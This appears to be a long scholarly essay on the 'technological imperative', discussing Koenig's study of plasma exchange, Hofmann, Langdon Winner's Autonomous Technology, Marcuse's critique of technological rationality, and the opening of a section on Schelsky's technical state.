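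In the early treatments, doctors ran the machine themselves and often didn't know what would happen next. Koenig wrote in her notes that one room looked like a deserted battlefield afterwards, with empty boxes everywhere and blood on the bed. Doctors, nurses and patients treated one another almost as colleagues. In the established units, a nurse sat at the controls, half reading the morning newspaper, and the doctor only ordered the procedure. One long-standing patient said the treatment was now almost like taking a tablet.

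The treatment still had problems. In one unit, about one exchange in three over two weeks had some difficulty, such as trouble getting a needle into a vein, but the nurses had learned to deal with these problems before they reached the doctor. Staff also developed small rituals. In one unit, the doctor who connected the patient would throw a bag of waste saline across the room into the sink and joke that a good shot guaranteed a quick treatment. Koenig argues that such habits made an uncertain therapy feel safe and normal, and that new doctors who learned it as a routine tended to accept it without question.

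On her account, doctors felt a moral obligation to provide it only at that point. While a treatment seemed experimental, they felt free to withhold it. Once it felt like standard care, they began giving it to patients outside the controlled trials of it. One doctor said that denying the exchange to a patient for the sake of a trial seemed like a "Buchenwald approach to medicine". The directors of hospital blood banks, who often controlled the machines, also found it hard to say no because they expected colleagues they turned away to buy their own machines, as happened in some hospitals.

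This is evidence against "can implies ought" even as a description of how doctors think. The doctors in the early units knew they could perform the exchange, but they didn't yet feel that they had to.

The study is also evidence that payment doesn't fully explain why the treatment spread. British doctors earned nothing extra from the exchanges, and they still wanted the machines. One of them submitted ten separate purchase orders for a single machine to avoid the health service's review of large purchases. American insurers officially didn't pay for experimental procedures, but in practice they paid for most of the early exchanges because hospitals could bill for them under existing codes. Koenig did not set out to compare the two countries, so her study can't show how much payment sped up the treatment's spread.

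A more serious weakness, which she acknowledges, is that she spoke almost entirely to people who had already chosen to use plasma exchange. Doctors who considered it and declined are missing from her sample, and they would be the best evidence that refusal was possible. Her interviews also can't fully separate the effect of routine from the effect of results. Doctors were seeing some patients improve during the same years, and a doctor who thinks a treatment works has a good reason to feel obliged to offer it.

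In the years Koenig studied, doctors used plasma exchange for both thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare clotting disease, and severe kidney disease from lupus. Later trials supported only the first use. In a Canadian trial reported in 1991, about a fifth of the patients with the clotting disease who had plasma exchange died within six months, compared with more than a third of those who only received plasma infusions. A trial published in 1992 found that adding plasma exchange to drugs did not help patients with the kidney disease. The feeling of obligation to use the treatment was justified for the first disease but apparently not for the second, so it was a poor guide. Insurers now write such distinctions into their policies. *Plasmapheresis/Plasma Exchange/Therapeutic Apheresis*, a coverage policy from the American insurer Aetna, counts the exchange as medically necessary for multiple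 sclerosis only when a patient has acute, severe symptoms that respond poorly to steroids.

Koenig doubted that better trials would solve the problem, because a hospital that sets up a trial has to buy the machine and train the staff, which begins to make the treatment routine. She was right about the risk, but the lupus trial gave doctors a reason to stop, which routine use would not have given them.

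### Responsibility for using a machine

Doctors who feel compelled to use a machine may also feel less responsible for using it. Hofmann (2002) reviewed the literature in *Is There a Technological Imperative in Health Care?* and found many descriptions and explanations of the imperative, not all of them worth considering. He counts the idea that technology reduces people's responsibility for their actions among the important ones.

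Koenig's evidence gives little support to that idea. The doctor who split his purchase into ten orders knew what he was doing. So did the blood bank directors, who could state their reason for giving in. Pressure can partly excuse a decision, more so for a junior doctor under orders than for the head of a department. But someone who gives in to pressure from colleagues has still made a decision, and he shares responsibility for it with those colleagues, not with the machine.

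Hofmann's *When means become ends* considers a stronger version, in which technology controls people, who can't undo what they have made and can only make the best of it. Medicine has counterexamples, such as gastric freezing. In the 1960s many American doctors treated stomach ulcers by passing a very cold liquid through a balloon in the stomach, but most had stopped by the time a large trial showed in 1969 that this worked no better than a sham treatment. Lobotomy supports the stronger version better. Koenig cites the psychologist Elliot Valenstein's finding that evidence of its failure was available very early, yet doctors kept operating until they had a drug, chlorpromazine, to use instead.

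Tests may be harder to give up than treatments, because a test can seem to succeed when it does no good. Commonwealth Fund's *Too Much Technology*, a summary of Hofmann's 2015 article, describes a "self-perpetuating loop" in which more accurate diagnosis leads doctors to find and treat more conditions, and the apparent success encourages further innovation. Suppose that 100 people have a dangerous form of a disease and 50 of them survive for five years. A more sensitive scan then finds another 100 people with a mild form that would never have harmed them. The five-year survival rate rises from 50 to 75 percent, and a doctor who sees these figures will believe that the scan saves lives, although nobody has lived any longer.

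No health service gives in to every such pressure. In *Teknologitemming* ("taming technology"), a chapter in Norwegian, Hofmann points out that technology makes far more possible than the available resources can cover. Every health service therefore already leaves some of it undone, whether or not anyone has thought carefully about which parts.

Doctors find it easier not to order a test or treatment when someone else takes the blame. In 2012 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of experts, recommended against routine blood tests for prostate cancer because they led many men to have harmful treatment for tumours that would never have caused them problems. American doctors ordered fewer of these tests over the next few years. In 2018 the panel revised its advice for men aged 55 to 69, recommending that each decide for himself after talking to his doctor.

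## Winner on drift, requirements and ends adapted to means

*Autonomous Technology* begins with people who say that technology is out of control, including the physicist Werner Heisenberg, the biologist René Dubos and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. Winner suspects that they are describing something real in misleading words. Most people assume that human beings understand and control what they make, and that a tool is neutral until somebody uses it. When experience keeps contradicting these assumptions, a sensible person may start to talk about runaway machines. Winner therefore treats the idea as a symptom and looks for ordinary processes that could produce it.

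Winner admits that this approach is one-sided. He invites readers to send him a list of changes that people truly chose, and promises to send back a list in agreement. He claims only that the word "chosen" doesn't fit some important changes. His claim is therefore harder to refute than Ellul's, because a single case of people refusing a technology doesn't count against it.

### Drift

Technological drift is change made up of many unplanned adaptations whose combined result nobody chose. The economist Robert Heilbroner had argued that technological determinism was a problem of a period when technical change had sped up and the means of guiding it were still rudimentary. Winner thought "drift" was a better name for this problem. Under drift, owners still control their own machines. A farmer decides when to spray his field, but nobody decides how much pesticide all the farmers together will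 put into the rivers.

Some results of an invention are impossible to foresee. Valdemar Poulsen, who invented magnetic recording, couldn't have known all the uses people would find for tape. Winner is more interested in harms that people could have foreseen but didn't try to limit, such as rising noise in cities. He calls these "not not intended", meaning that the original plan contained nothing to prevent them. In his view, people leave out the precautions because they expect a new technology to bring benefits its makers didn't plan, and they don't want to lose them. He calls this "voluntary determinism".

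The phrase is odd, but it answers the charge that Winner makes people helpless, because he thinks they consent to the drift. He also recognizes that uncertainty is not new, and quotes Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, who warned some 2,500 years ago that nobody can tell how an action will end. Solon was urging caution, but Winner thinks modern societies treat the same uncertainty as part of progress.

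Drift is also a problem for a common theory of democracy. Political scientists such as Robert Dahl described American politics as a contest among groups that know their interests and organize to defend them. Winner objects that people often don't know a technology threatens their interests until it has harmed them, and by then they can do little but ask for compensation. He jokingly calls this "barndoor closure".

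The tomato harvester in Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) fits this description. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cut the whole plant and shook off the fruit, and they bred tougher tomatoes to survive it. The machine saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost, and a legal aid organization was suing the university on behalf of farm workers and others. Winner knew of nobody who had accused the researchers of a plot.

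Winner leaves out an important cause, though. At the end of 1964 Congress let the bracero programme expire, under which Mexican labourers had come to pick American crops for low wages. Hardly any California growers had used the tomato harvester in 1963, but by 1968 machines picked nearly all the state's canning tomatoes. Supporters of ending the programme had hoped to raise American farm workers' wages. Nobody in Congress chose the result, so "drift" is still a fair word for it, but one public decision caused much of what Winner attributes to an ongoing process.

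Many reformers of the time wanted experts to study the effects of new technologies in advance and warn the people affected. Winner doubted that more data would help a society so unwilling to act on it. He noticed that the National Academy of Sciences, in a report favouring such studies, kept promising not to restrain technology. Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. That decision is only weak support for Winner, because the new Republican majority wanted to save money, but it suggests that legislators thought they could manage without the warnings.

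### What the Skolts chose

The Skolt Lapps replaced their skis and dogsleds with snowmobiles to herd reindeer faster, and they did. But the reindeer also went wild, which the herders had neither chosen nor expected. Winner reports from Pelto's study that the females also bore fewer calves, possibly because the mechanized roundups made them run so hard while pregnant, and the herds shrank sharply.

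So families had fewer animals just when they needed cash for a snowmobile and its upkeep. Those who handled the machines and the money well could afford washing machines, telephones and chain saws. The losers included people steeped in the old ways of herding. Some became unemployed, which the Skolts had never known, and others swallowed their pride and worked for wages.

Winner writes that from one point of view the Skolts knew exactly what they were doing, and from another they "never knew what hit them". He distinguishes between choosing and adapting. The Skolts chose the snowmobile, but afterwards they mostly adapted to conditions it created.

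A family that kept its skis was in trouble because everyone's reindeer had gone wild, including its own. Its neighbours weren't trying to take its animals or customers, as a factory owner takes customers from a craftsman.

The Skolts might have acted together to limit snowmobiles. Reindeer owners in Finland belong to local associations that organize the roundups, so they had a place to discuss a limit. But they would have had to foresee that the reindeer would go wild, because once that had happened, the herders who had gained most from snowmobiles would have had good reason to oppose any limit.

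### The means to the means

Winner bases the functional sense of the technological imperative on a definition of technologies as "structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". He explains this demand without appealing to any occult force. People who have chosen a means to a result they want must also provide whatever that means requires, or they won't get the result. Some of these requirements are instrumental, such as trained operators and other equipment. Others are economic, such as a steady supply of fuel, materials and labour.

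Winner takes an example from the historian David Landes. In the Industrial Revolution, textile machines needed power, so mill owners bought steam engines. The engines and machines needed iron and coal, and making the iron took more coal. The need to move all of this over land encouraged people to build railways, which needed still more iron. No one had to plan the sequence, because each purchase met a need created by an earlier one.

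The adjustment can even come before the technology. A government that wants industry may change its schools, laws and customs to match those of industrial countries before the first factory opens. Winner thinks the imperative also acquires moral force. Once people rely on electricity for many basic activities, anyone who questions the need for another power station looks foolish or malicious. He compares having a technology to having a child, since the first decision commits a person to a long series of others, many of them unexpected.

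Electricity is a good test of this argument, and it shows that Winner overstated how much people must supply to keep a technology running. American consumption had been growing by about 7 percent a year, doubling every ten years, and in the early 1970s utilities ordered power stations on the assumption that this would continue. After the oil crisis of 1973, prices rose and growth fell below 3 percent a year. Utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear reactors, and in 1983 a public power agency in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds sold to pay for two of them. People still needed electricity, but how much they needed depended partly on what it cost.

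In November 1978, Austrians voted against starting a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf that they had already paid for and built. The majority was about 30,000 in some 3.2 million votes, and the station has never run. The utilities then built a coal-fired station nearby. The vote counts against the idea that people must use a technology once they have invested in it, but the coal station supports Winner's broader point. Austrians rejected one means of making electricity, but few considered doing without the electricity.

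### Reverse adaptation

Reverse adaptation is the adjustment of human ends to fit the available technical means. In its simplest form, people apply the standards of technical work to the rest of their lives. Winner's example is the speed-reading course, which treats reading as a way to take in the most information per minute. By that standard, someone who stops to think about a sentence is a poor reader, even if they were reading in order to think.

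He also describes American college entrance tests, which machines could score only if students marked one of several printed answers. An official of the testing organization reported that teachers would stop requiring writing if the tests didn't include it. Under pressure from the University of California, a large customer, the organization added an essay to its main test in 2005, but it dropped the essay for most students in 2021.

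Winner's more ambitious argument is that large organizations have a reason to control the purposes they serve. A company that runs a national network depends on suppliers, customers and officials, and a failure by any of them can stop its work. Its managers therefore plan far ahead and try to control whatever could disrupt the plan. That includes the company's purposes, since customers may lose interest and legislators may set new goals.

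Following Galbraith, Winner says that large firms control their markets by buying up suppliers, using their size to set prices and signing long contracts that fix prices in advance. They can also gain influence over the officials who regulate them, as American railways, oil companies and utilities did, so that rules on safety and price reflect what the firms need.

An organization that has achieved its purpose may look for another. After the Moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle and colonies in the asteroids, always arguing that the country shouldn't break up such a capable team. Organizations can also use advertising to stimulate the needs they serve, or find a crisis that only they can solve. According to Winner, whenever Congress loses interest, the Defense Department has evidence ready of some new "gap" in American weapons. He thought American power companies used both methods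 when they advertised luxury appliances while warning of an energy crisis.

These efforts often fail. General Motors, one of Galbraith's examples, sold nearly half the new cars in the United States in the 1970s but less than a fifth by the 2010s, largely because Americans bought Japanese cars. In 1978 Congress voted to abolish the board that had protected airlines from price competition, although most of the big airlines objected. But the "endless crusade for a new manned bomber" that Winner complained of in 1977 succeeded. President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber that June, but President Reagan revived it in 1981, and the Air Force bought 100.

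Examples like these can't show how common reverse adaptation is. Winner suggests measuring how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending fits this pattern, but doesn't do it. He hypothesizes that organizations will set their own ends more often as large systems take over more of social life.

### What governs

A critic could explain most of these examples by the self-interest of managers and officials, who want to keep their jobs and budgets. Winner would answer that replacing them would make little difference, because their successors would face the same pressures. This is why he asks what governs and not only who governs. A senator needs no technical training to see that cancelling a project would eliminate jobs in her state, and she will vote to keep it. Winner calls this technocracy, even though no technician is in charge.

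Winner departs from Ellul, who expected the state to coordinate all techniques from the centre. Winner thinks the large systems are strong enough to resist this and generally press the state for what they need. He also avoids Ellul's claim that efficiency settles every choice, relying on several processes that have separate causes and don't need a will of their own.

Winner's boldest claim, made against the Marxists, is that whichever class holds power will have to take approximately the same steps to maintain large technologies. Lenin's career supports him. In 1914 Lenin denounced Frederick Taylor's methods of factory management as enslavement to the machine, but in 1918, when he had an economy to run, he told the Soviet government to study and teach them. Winner's claim holds up less well outside the factory. Soviet planners gave priority to trams and underground railways, and in the 1970s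 Soviet citizens owned only a small fraction as many cars per person as Americans did. The rulers' aims had a large effect on which technologies people lived with.

Very little of this depends on competition. Early in the book Winner quotes Heisenberg, who thought that science and technology had made some nations so strong that others had to take them up. Winner presents this short version of the argument from rivalry as one more statement that technology is beyond control, and doesn't build his case on it. He treats the arms race mostly as a convenience for two defence establishments that can each point to the other to justify growth.

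If Winner is right, a truce between rivals would not be enough to restore people's choices. The Skolts would have had the same trouble with wild reindeer even without any rivalry among them. Competition can even weaken reverse adaptation, as it did when Japanese firms broke General Motors' hold on its market.

### The atomic bomb as a test

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner asks whether a technology can itself favour one form of power over another. Sometimes a designer settles a political question by choosing one of several possible designs. His best-known example is the low bridges that Robert Moses built over the Long Island parkways, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. Winner, relying on Moses's biographer Robert Caro, says Moses wanted to keep out buses and therefore poor and black passengers. The sociologist Bernward Joerges weakened this account in 1999 by pointing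 out that the rules already barred buses from such parkways and that other roads led to Jones Beach.

The Chicago reaper factory of Cyrus McCormick II is a better case. In the 1880s McCormick spent about $500,000 on moulding machines that unskilled men could run, in order to destroy the union of skilled moulders. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, once the union was gone. He chose the less efficient method to gain power over his workers, which is also evidence against Ellul's view that efficiency determines which methods are adopted.

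Winner then considers a stronger claim, that some technologies *require* a particular form of authority, whoever designs or owns them. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that workers who took over a cotton mill would still have to obey a fixed timetable, because the steam engine set the pace. Other technologies are only *compatible* with a form of authority. Advocates of solar power said it suited small, self-governing communities, but didn't claim it made people democratic. Winner expected its political effects to depend on the equipment and institutions people built around it. He was right to be cautious, since companies now run solar farms that cover thousands of acres.

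Winner's clearest case of a requirement is the atomic bomb. He argues that because the bomb is so deadly, any government that has one must keep it under a centralized, rigid chain of command, closed to influences that could make its use unpredictable. This applies only to the organization that handles the bomb. The rest of society can remain democratic, though it has to keep the habits of secrecy and command from spreading.

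The claim holds up well within those limits. Dictatorships and democracies have both built the bomb, and none of them lets its soldiers vote on using it. But the bomb's dangers explain only why somebody must be in command, and that could be a group, so governments have more latitude than Winner's description suggests. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, while India gives the decision to a council that the prime minister chairs. The United States could adopt a similar rule without giving up the bomb.

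Winner was less successful in extending the argument to plutonium. He drew on Russell Ayres, who warned in 1975 that if power companies recycled plutonium as reactor fuel, governments would have to prevent its theft with surveillance and perhaps emergency powers over ordinary citizens. France has used recycled plutonium in its reactors since 1987 and moves it under armed guard, but it has not taken emergency powers over the population to protect it. Recycling plutonium required guards and secrecy, but it was only compatible with the wider loss of liberty that Ayres feared and did not require it.

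### Taking things apart to learn from them

Winner compares modern societies to Victor Frankenstein. In Mary Shelley's novel, the creature begins by asking for a place among people and turns violent after its maker abandons it. Winner thinks societies likewise release technologies and then stop looking after them. He wants technologies that ordinary people can understand and alter, that create less dependence, and that the people affected help to plan. But he doubts that such principles will achieve much, since existing systems are already in place and nobody knows how to replace them.

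He therefore proposes a way to find out, which he calls epistemological Luddism. People would agree to disconnect a technology for a while, notice what they missed and how their habits had depended on it, and then decide whether to reconnect it. An institution could do the same with a link in its own organization. He also suggests leaving some systems unrepaired when they break down. The name refers to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, but Winner rules out smashing machines or endangering anyone.

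Winner expected people to call this impractical and answered that this was "precisely the point". If people have lost the habit of judging practical arrangements, any attempt to recover it will look impractical at first. This reply is too easy, because anyone could use it to defend a bad proposal. Cases in which people have tried something like his idea support it better.

In 1986, San Francisco's voters refused to tear down the Embarcadero Freeway, an elevated road that cut the city off from its waterfront. An earthquake closed it in 1989, and drivers found other routes. The closure gave people information that the voters of 1986 had lacked, and the city demolished the road instead of repairing it, though merchants in Chinatown protested that they were losing customers.

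The economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues came closer to Winner's deliberate experiment when they paid some American Facebook users to leave the service for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Those who left became slightly happier and knew less about the news. Weeks after they were free to return, they still used Facebook about a fifth less than those who had stayed. They had learned something about their own habits but couldn't find out what would happen if everyone left.

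Winner made his proposal sound smaller in later years. The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann quotes a 2020 interview in which Winner recommends "tiny, modest steps". Winner also recalls asking students to give up a technology they relied on for a week and write down what happened. That year he shared the Bernal Prize, an award for social studies of science and technology. In a response to Winner's prize lecture, Nordmann describes the method mainly as an exercise in imagination. A person looks at two worlds in one picture, such as a whale surfacing near a nuclear reactor on the California coast, and begins to question what had seemed fixed. On this reading, Winner did not want to return to nature or escape technology, and the way forward probably involves more and better technologies.

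This account is fair to the interview but makes the 1977 book sound milder than it is, since Winner suggested there that failing systems be left to die. Students can question their habits by giving up their telephones for a week, but doing so doesn't enable them to stop a city from extending its motorways.

Nordmann also calls the coronavirus pandemic a large-scale experiment in Luddism, because it disrupted ways of life that had seemed settled. Before 2020 Americans worked well under a tenth of their paid days at home. Three years later, long after most offices had reopened, the share was still about a quarter. Many employers had believed that the work required an office until they were forced to close theirs. Their staff could work at home because they had computers and video calls, so they gave up one set of technical arrangements by depending more on another.

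## Marcuse on technological rationality as political domination

Winner thought that any class that took power would have to run its large technologies much as the previous class had. Marcuse agreed that a change of owners was not enough, but he thought workers who took over a factory would have to rebuild its machinery too, or they would still have to submit to it.

In his 1941 essay, Marcuse still held that technics "by itself" could promote liberty as well as authoritarian rule. His example of efficient technics in the service of terror was Nazi Germany, which he correctly predicted would fall to a more efficient power. He overrated German efficiency, however, since British factories built about 20,000 aircraft that year and German factories about 12,000. The essay also introduced technological rationality, a concept he kept in his 1964 book. He used the term for a way of reasoning that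 considers only effective control and so serves existing power.

### The driver and the machine attendant

The 1941 essay contrasts technological rationality with an ideal from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, in which a rational person worked out his own real interests and rejected any rule he couldn't justify to himself. Marcuse thought giant firms had taught people to reason differently. An efficient employee looks for the best means to a goal somebody else has set, and his employer rewards him for it.

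Marcuse's example is a man driving to a distant place. He picks his route from a road map, which shows lakes and mountains as obstacles to get around. Signs direct him, billboards suggest when to stop for a drink, and the road builders have put a parking space where the view is best. Other people have done his thinking for him, perhaps better than he would have, and he gets what he wants. Each time he obeys, it is sensible to do so, because he would gain nothing by ignoring the signs, and anyone who ignored them to assert his freedom would be eccentric.

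To describe the worker, Marcuse quotes the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who described the machine operator as an attendant who keeps pace with the machine and helps where its work is incomplete. The operator has good reason to obey, because otherwise he spoils the product or hurts himself. 馬渡 examines Veblen's influence on the essay.

The two cases differ more than Marcuse allows. The driver chose where to go and can leave the highway at the next exit if he doesn't mind arriving late, while the operator chose neither the product nor the speed of the line. A manager sets the speed and may raise it because orders have come in, but the operator experiences that decision only as a faster machine. Marcuse was trying to describe this situation, in which obeying a person feels like adjusting to a fact.

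Frederick Taylor presented the same thing as a virtue. In a passage that Marcuse quotes, Taylor wrote that scientific management replaces force and opinion with fact and law, so that even a worker's protest comes under a code that binds both sides. Workers could still see that they were being controlled. In 1911 moulders at the Watertown Arsenal, an army factory in Massachusetts, walked out when an expert began timing them with a stopwatch. Congress investigated, and from 1915 until 1949 it barred the army from paying for such timing.

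### How domination turns into administration

Marcuse (1964), in *One-Dimensional Man*, made these observations part of an argument about industrial society as a whole. He starts with science, where physicists since Galileo have described nature by what they can measure and have left out the purposes that earlier thinkers saw in it. A forest is then described as a number of cubic metres of timber, and nobody can tell from that number whether to cut the trees down. Marcuse thinks that people who describe nature this way have already conceived of it as material for control.

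Employers and officials then take the same approach to people, treating workers as interchangeable units of labour measured in hours. These methods raise output so much that most people in rich countries live better than their parents did. Anyone who rejects the whole arrangement therefore seems to reject the food and housing that come with it, and looks neurotic to his neighbours.

Marcuse writes that domination is "transfigured into administration", so the people in charge no longer have to look like rulers. A serf knew his lord, but an employee of a large company deals with managers who have their own budgets and schedules to meet. People lose sight of who profits because decisions that serve somebody's interest reach them as technical requirements.

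This argument is weakest where it moves from controlling nature to controlling people. Marcuse leaves aside how the two were connected historically and tries to show that scientific reasoning is inherently a tool, and that it prepares the way for technology as a form of social control. But people can also use scientific methods against the powerful. In the 1950s the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill sorted some 40,000 doctors by how much they smoked and counted the deaths in each group. Their study treated the doctors as units in a table, yet its results became evidence against one of the world's richest industries.

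On Marcuse's account, people go along with technology mainly because they benefit from complying. As long as the goods keep coming, compliance really is the sensible choice for most individuals, and no rival has to defeat them to secure it. He notes that the police, the armed forces and the fear of losing one's livelihood also still enforce compliance, and that people who get few of the goods face plain brutality.

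He was unsure how long this could last. He says the book will "vacillate" between the hypothesis that advanced industrial society can contain any fundamental change for the foreseeable future and the hypothesis that forces exist that could break it open. Events in France soon supported both. In May 1968 students occupied universities and between seven and ten million workers went on strike, in a country more prosperous than it had ever been. The government, employers and unions negotiated large pay rises, including about 35 percent on the minimum wage. After some resistance the strikers went back to work, and in June the government's supporters won a large majority in parliament.

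### One-dimensional thought and false needs

Marcuse calls thought one-dimensional when people either reject ideas that go beyond the existing order or translate them into its terms. One of his examples comes from interviews at the Hawthorne works, an American telephone equipment factory near Chicago. A worker complained that piece rates were too low. The interviewer learned that the man's wife was in hospital and he was worried about the bills, and the researchers concluded that the complaint was really about the bills. A personnel officer could help with those, but nobody was still asking whether the rates were too low.

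Marcuse connects this habit with the physicist Percy Bridgman's view that a concept such as length means only the operations used to measure it. If "free" likewise means only whatever the institutions of the Free World do, nobody can criticise those institutions as unfree.

Marcuse thinks people's wants become just as limited. He calls a need false if particular social interests impose it on people to repress them and it perpetuates toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. He includes most needs to relax, have fun and follow advertisements, however much people enjoy satisfying them. Only the needs for food, clothing and housing, at the standard a society can attain, have an unqualified claim to be satisfied. Under Mumford's magnificent bribe, people could still see what they had given up for the goods, but Marcuse thinks their wishes have changed along with their possessions, so they hardly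 notice a loss.

Marcuse himself raised the obvious objection that nobody has the authority to tell other people that their needs are false. He answered that individuals must decide, but only once they are free to give their own answer, and that no tribunal may justly decide for them in the meantime. His answer rules out government by philosophers, but it is circular, because people become free by getting rid of their false needs and can't reliably tell which needs those are until they are free.

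Part of the idea survives the objection, because people sometimes have wants that they themselves would rather not have. About two-thirds of American smokers tell government surveys that they want to stop. The students who would have paid to have everyone at their university leave TikTok were in a similar position. Such a want, when somebody else profits from it, is close to what Marcuse meant by a false need. But few people feel that way about a hi-fi set or a split-level home, two of the things in which he says people find their souls. Without evidence that people would rather not have a need, calling it false shows only that the critic doesn't share it.

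### Two claims about technology and power

Marcuse makes two claims about technology and doesn't always distinguish them. The first is that powerful groups have shaped technology and used it for their own ends. The second is that technical reason is itself a project of domination, whoever uses it. In *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, Feenberg traces the first claim to Marx and finds the second closer in spirit to Ellul and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger.

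The introduction to *One-Dimensional Man* supports the claim about powerful groups. Marcuse writes there that the way a society organizes its members' lives is one choice among historical alternatives, and that this choice "results from the play of the dominant interests". Once the choice is part of the basic institutions, it tends to exclude the alternatives. On this view, industrial society could have taken a different direction, and still could if different people made the choice.

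Elsewhere in the book Marcuse goes much further, writing that domination now extends itself "not only through technology but as technology". He also argues that the principles of modern science were structured from the start in a way that suited control, even when individual scientists had no practical aim.

Both claims appear again in his essay on the German sociologist Max Weber, which came out in German in 1964 and in English in *Negations* (1968). Weber had called modern business formally rational because its owners could calculate costs and results exactly, whatever they produced. Marcuse replied that this calculation took private owners and propertyless workers for granted. An ordinary company, for example, treats wages as a cost to keep down, whereas members of a workers' cooperative might count them among the purposes of the business. This argument is about capitalism, and it doesn't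 establish Marcuse's further suggestion that the very concept of technical reason might be ideological.

If powerful groups have shaped technology to serve their purposes, a freer society can redesign the machines and keep existing physics, but if domination lies in the way scientists conceive of nature, that society would need a new physics as well. Interpreters disagree about which view was fundamental to Marcuse. Feenberg thinks that Marcuse remained in some sense a follower of Heidegger, his former teacher, while Abromeit argues that for Marcuse social and historical factors ultimately determine technology. The passage on dominant interests supports Abromeit's reading, because in it Marcuse treats even the technical project as the result of a social choice.

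### The permanent enemy

Marcuse thought that the Cold War largely prevented citizens of a rich society from arguing about what to do with its wealth. Arms production kept people employed, and fear of the enemy brought parties and classes together. He quotes the point, from a 1963 discussion of American unions, that a union can't turn missile workers against their company while union and company lobby Congress together for missile contracts. He writes that the Enemy is "permanent", a normal condition rather than an emergency. He adds that for the rulers on both sides the real enemy is the possibility of liberation.

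American labour history gives Marcuse some support. In 1949 and 1950 the Congress of Industrial Organizations, one of the country's two large union federations, expelled eleven unions that it accused of following the Communist Party. But the conflict with communism could also help domestic opposition. In 1952 the Justice Department argued against school segregation before the Supreme Court, partly on the ground that racial discrimination supplied communists with propaganda. The Court ruled against school segregation in 1954.

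Marcuse means that the threat helps to prevent change at home, and it could do this even if people greatly exaggerated it. He says that growing productivity and high living standards don't depend on the threat, but using them to keep society as it is does. Most of this differs from an argument from rivalry like Ellul's, that a country which declined a weapon would lose to one that built it.

When he discusses automation, Marcuse does argue that rivalry can compel a society to adopt a technology. American unions were resisting machines that would replace their members. Marcuse expected the Soviet Union, which could overrule such resistance, to automate faster once it reached a certain technical level, and thought this would compel the West to speed up too. In 1941 he had quoted another writer's remark that any technical advantage one competitor gains becomes a necessity to the rest, "on pain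 of defeat". The Soviet challenge never came. From the 1970s, however, American car and steel makers lost customers to Japanese and European firms, and many automated in response. The West did face the pressure Marcuse expected, but much of it came from allies, which governments could not present as military enemies.

Unlike Ellul, Marcuse also saw some hope in rivalry. Soviet officials had a reason to halt progress before people had enough wealth and free time to do without them, but he thought competition with the West might keep them from doing so. He also thought complete automation would be incompatible with capitalism, which depends on employing people, so if competition forced capitalists to automate, they might undermine their own system.

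### Different machines and a different science

Marcuse wanted people to keep using machines. In 1941 he warned that enemies of technics readily join forces with a "terroristic technocracy". In the ninth chapter of *One-Dimensional Man* he says that a free society would keep the existing technical base, since all human freedom depends on it, and rebuild it for different ends. Those ends would guide the construction of the machinery as well as its use. Scientists could calculate, for instance, the least labour that would meet everyone's vital needs. He distinguishes repressive mastery of nature from a liberating kind that reduces misery, violence and cruelty, which would presumably include wiping out smallpox.

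He also expected scientists in a peaceful world to develop different concepts of nature and "establish essentially different facts". Habermas objected that the idea of a "new science" was incoherent. Agger places their disagreement within a long dispute among Marxists and notes that Marcuse rejected Lenin's view that knowledge reflects reality. If people's purposes help shape what they know, scientists with other purposes might understand nature differently.

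The idea makes sense in a modest form. Primatologists used to write down whatever caught their eye, which was often males fighting. In 1974 the American biologist Jeanne Altmann recommended watching each animal in turn for a set time, and researchers then learned much more about the part females play in a group. They established these different facts through better sampling, and sceptics could check the results in the usual way. The example does not suggest that a free society would find a different boiling point for water. Marcuse seems to have recognised the difficulty. He admitted that readers could fairly suspect him of reviving the idea of purposes in nature, and could only assert that he intended nothing so "obscurantist".

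Feenberg, who had been Marcuse's student, kept the argument about machinery but removed its dependence on a new science. He argues that several designs usually work well enough, that social interests decide among them, and that the winning design embodies the values of whoever prevailed. One of his examples is the boiler on American steamboats. Explosions killed or injured thousands of people in the first half of the nineteenth century, while owners resisted regulation. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stricter one in 1852, which required regular pressure tests. Engineers today think of a safe boiler as simply a proper boiler, rather than as a compromise between efficiency and politics.

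This gives Marcuse's hope a practical form, since people have already changed designs in this way. In *Marcuse or Habermas* (1996), Feenberg finds much of Habermas's case persuasive but thinks he concedes far too much to the idea of autonomous technology. The drawback of Feenberg's version is that a critic can no longer condemn technical reason as a whole. He has to show, for each machine, whose values the design embodies and that another design would work. The other design may also be more expensive. Congress could require safer boilers because the law applied to every steamboat, but an owner who paid for them on his own might have lost passengers to a cheaper, more dangerous boat.

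## Schelsky's technical state and Habermas's critique of technocratic consciousness

When Congress tightened the rules for steamboat boilers, legislators visibly overruled the boat owners. Marcuse thought modern administration hides this kind of power, while Helmut Schelsky thought it was dying out. Schelsky made his argument in "Der Mensch in der wissenschaftlichen Zivilisation" ("Man in scientific civilization"), a lecture he gave on 15 March 1961 to a research association in the West German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Germans debated its account of the state for more than a decade, although Haring explains in *Herrschaft der Experten oder Herrschaft des Sachzwangs?*, a study of theories of technocracy, that Schelsky brought in the state only to illustrate a lecture about the place of human beings in the industrial world.

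### From tools to constraints

Schelsky started from the philosopher Arnold Gehlen, who described humans as deficient animals that make tools to compensate for what their bodies lack. Schelsky thought modern technology had gone well beyond this. Engineers break an object or an action down into elements that don't occur separately in nature, then recombine them in whatever way works best. Chemists, for example, built nylon from simple substances rather than by improving wool. He thought people now approached everything in this way, including one another, through psychology and the theory of organization.

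In Schelsky's account, people live in a world they have made, and that world imposes requirements on them. Every technical success immediately becomes a social and psychological problem that has only a technical solution. Once millions of people drive, for instance, children get run over, and a government needs traffic lights, driving tests and road safety lessons. People can plan only for the next problem, since they can't foresee the ones after it.

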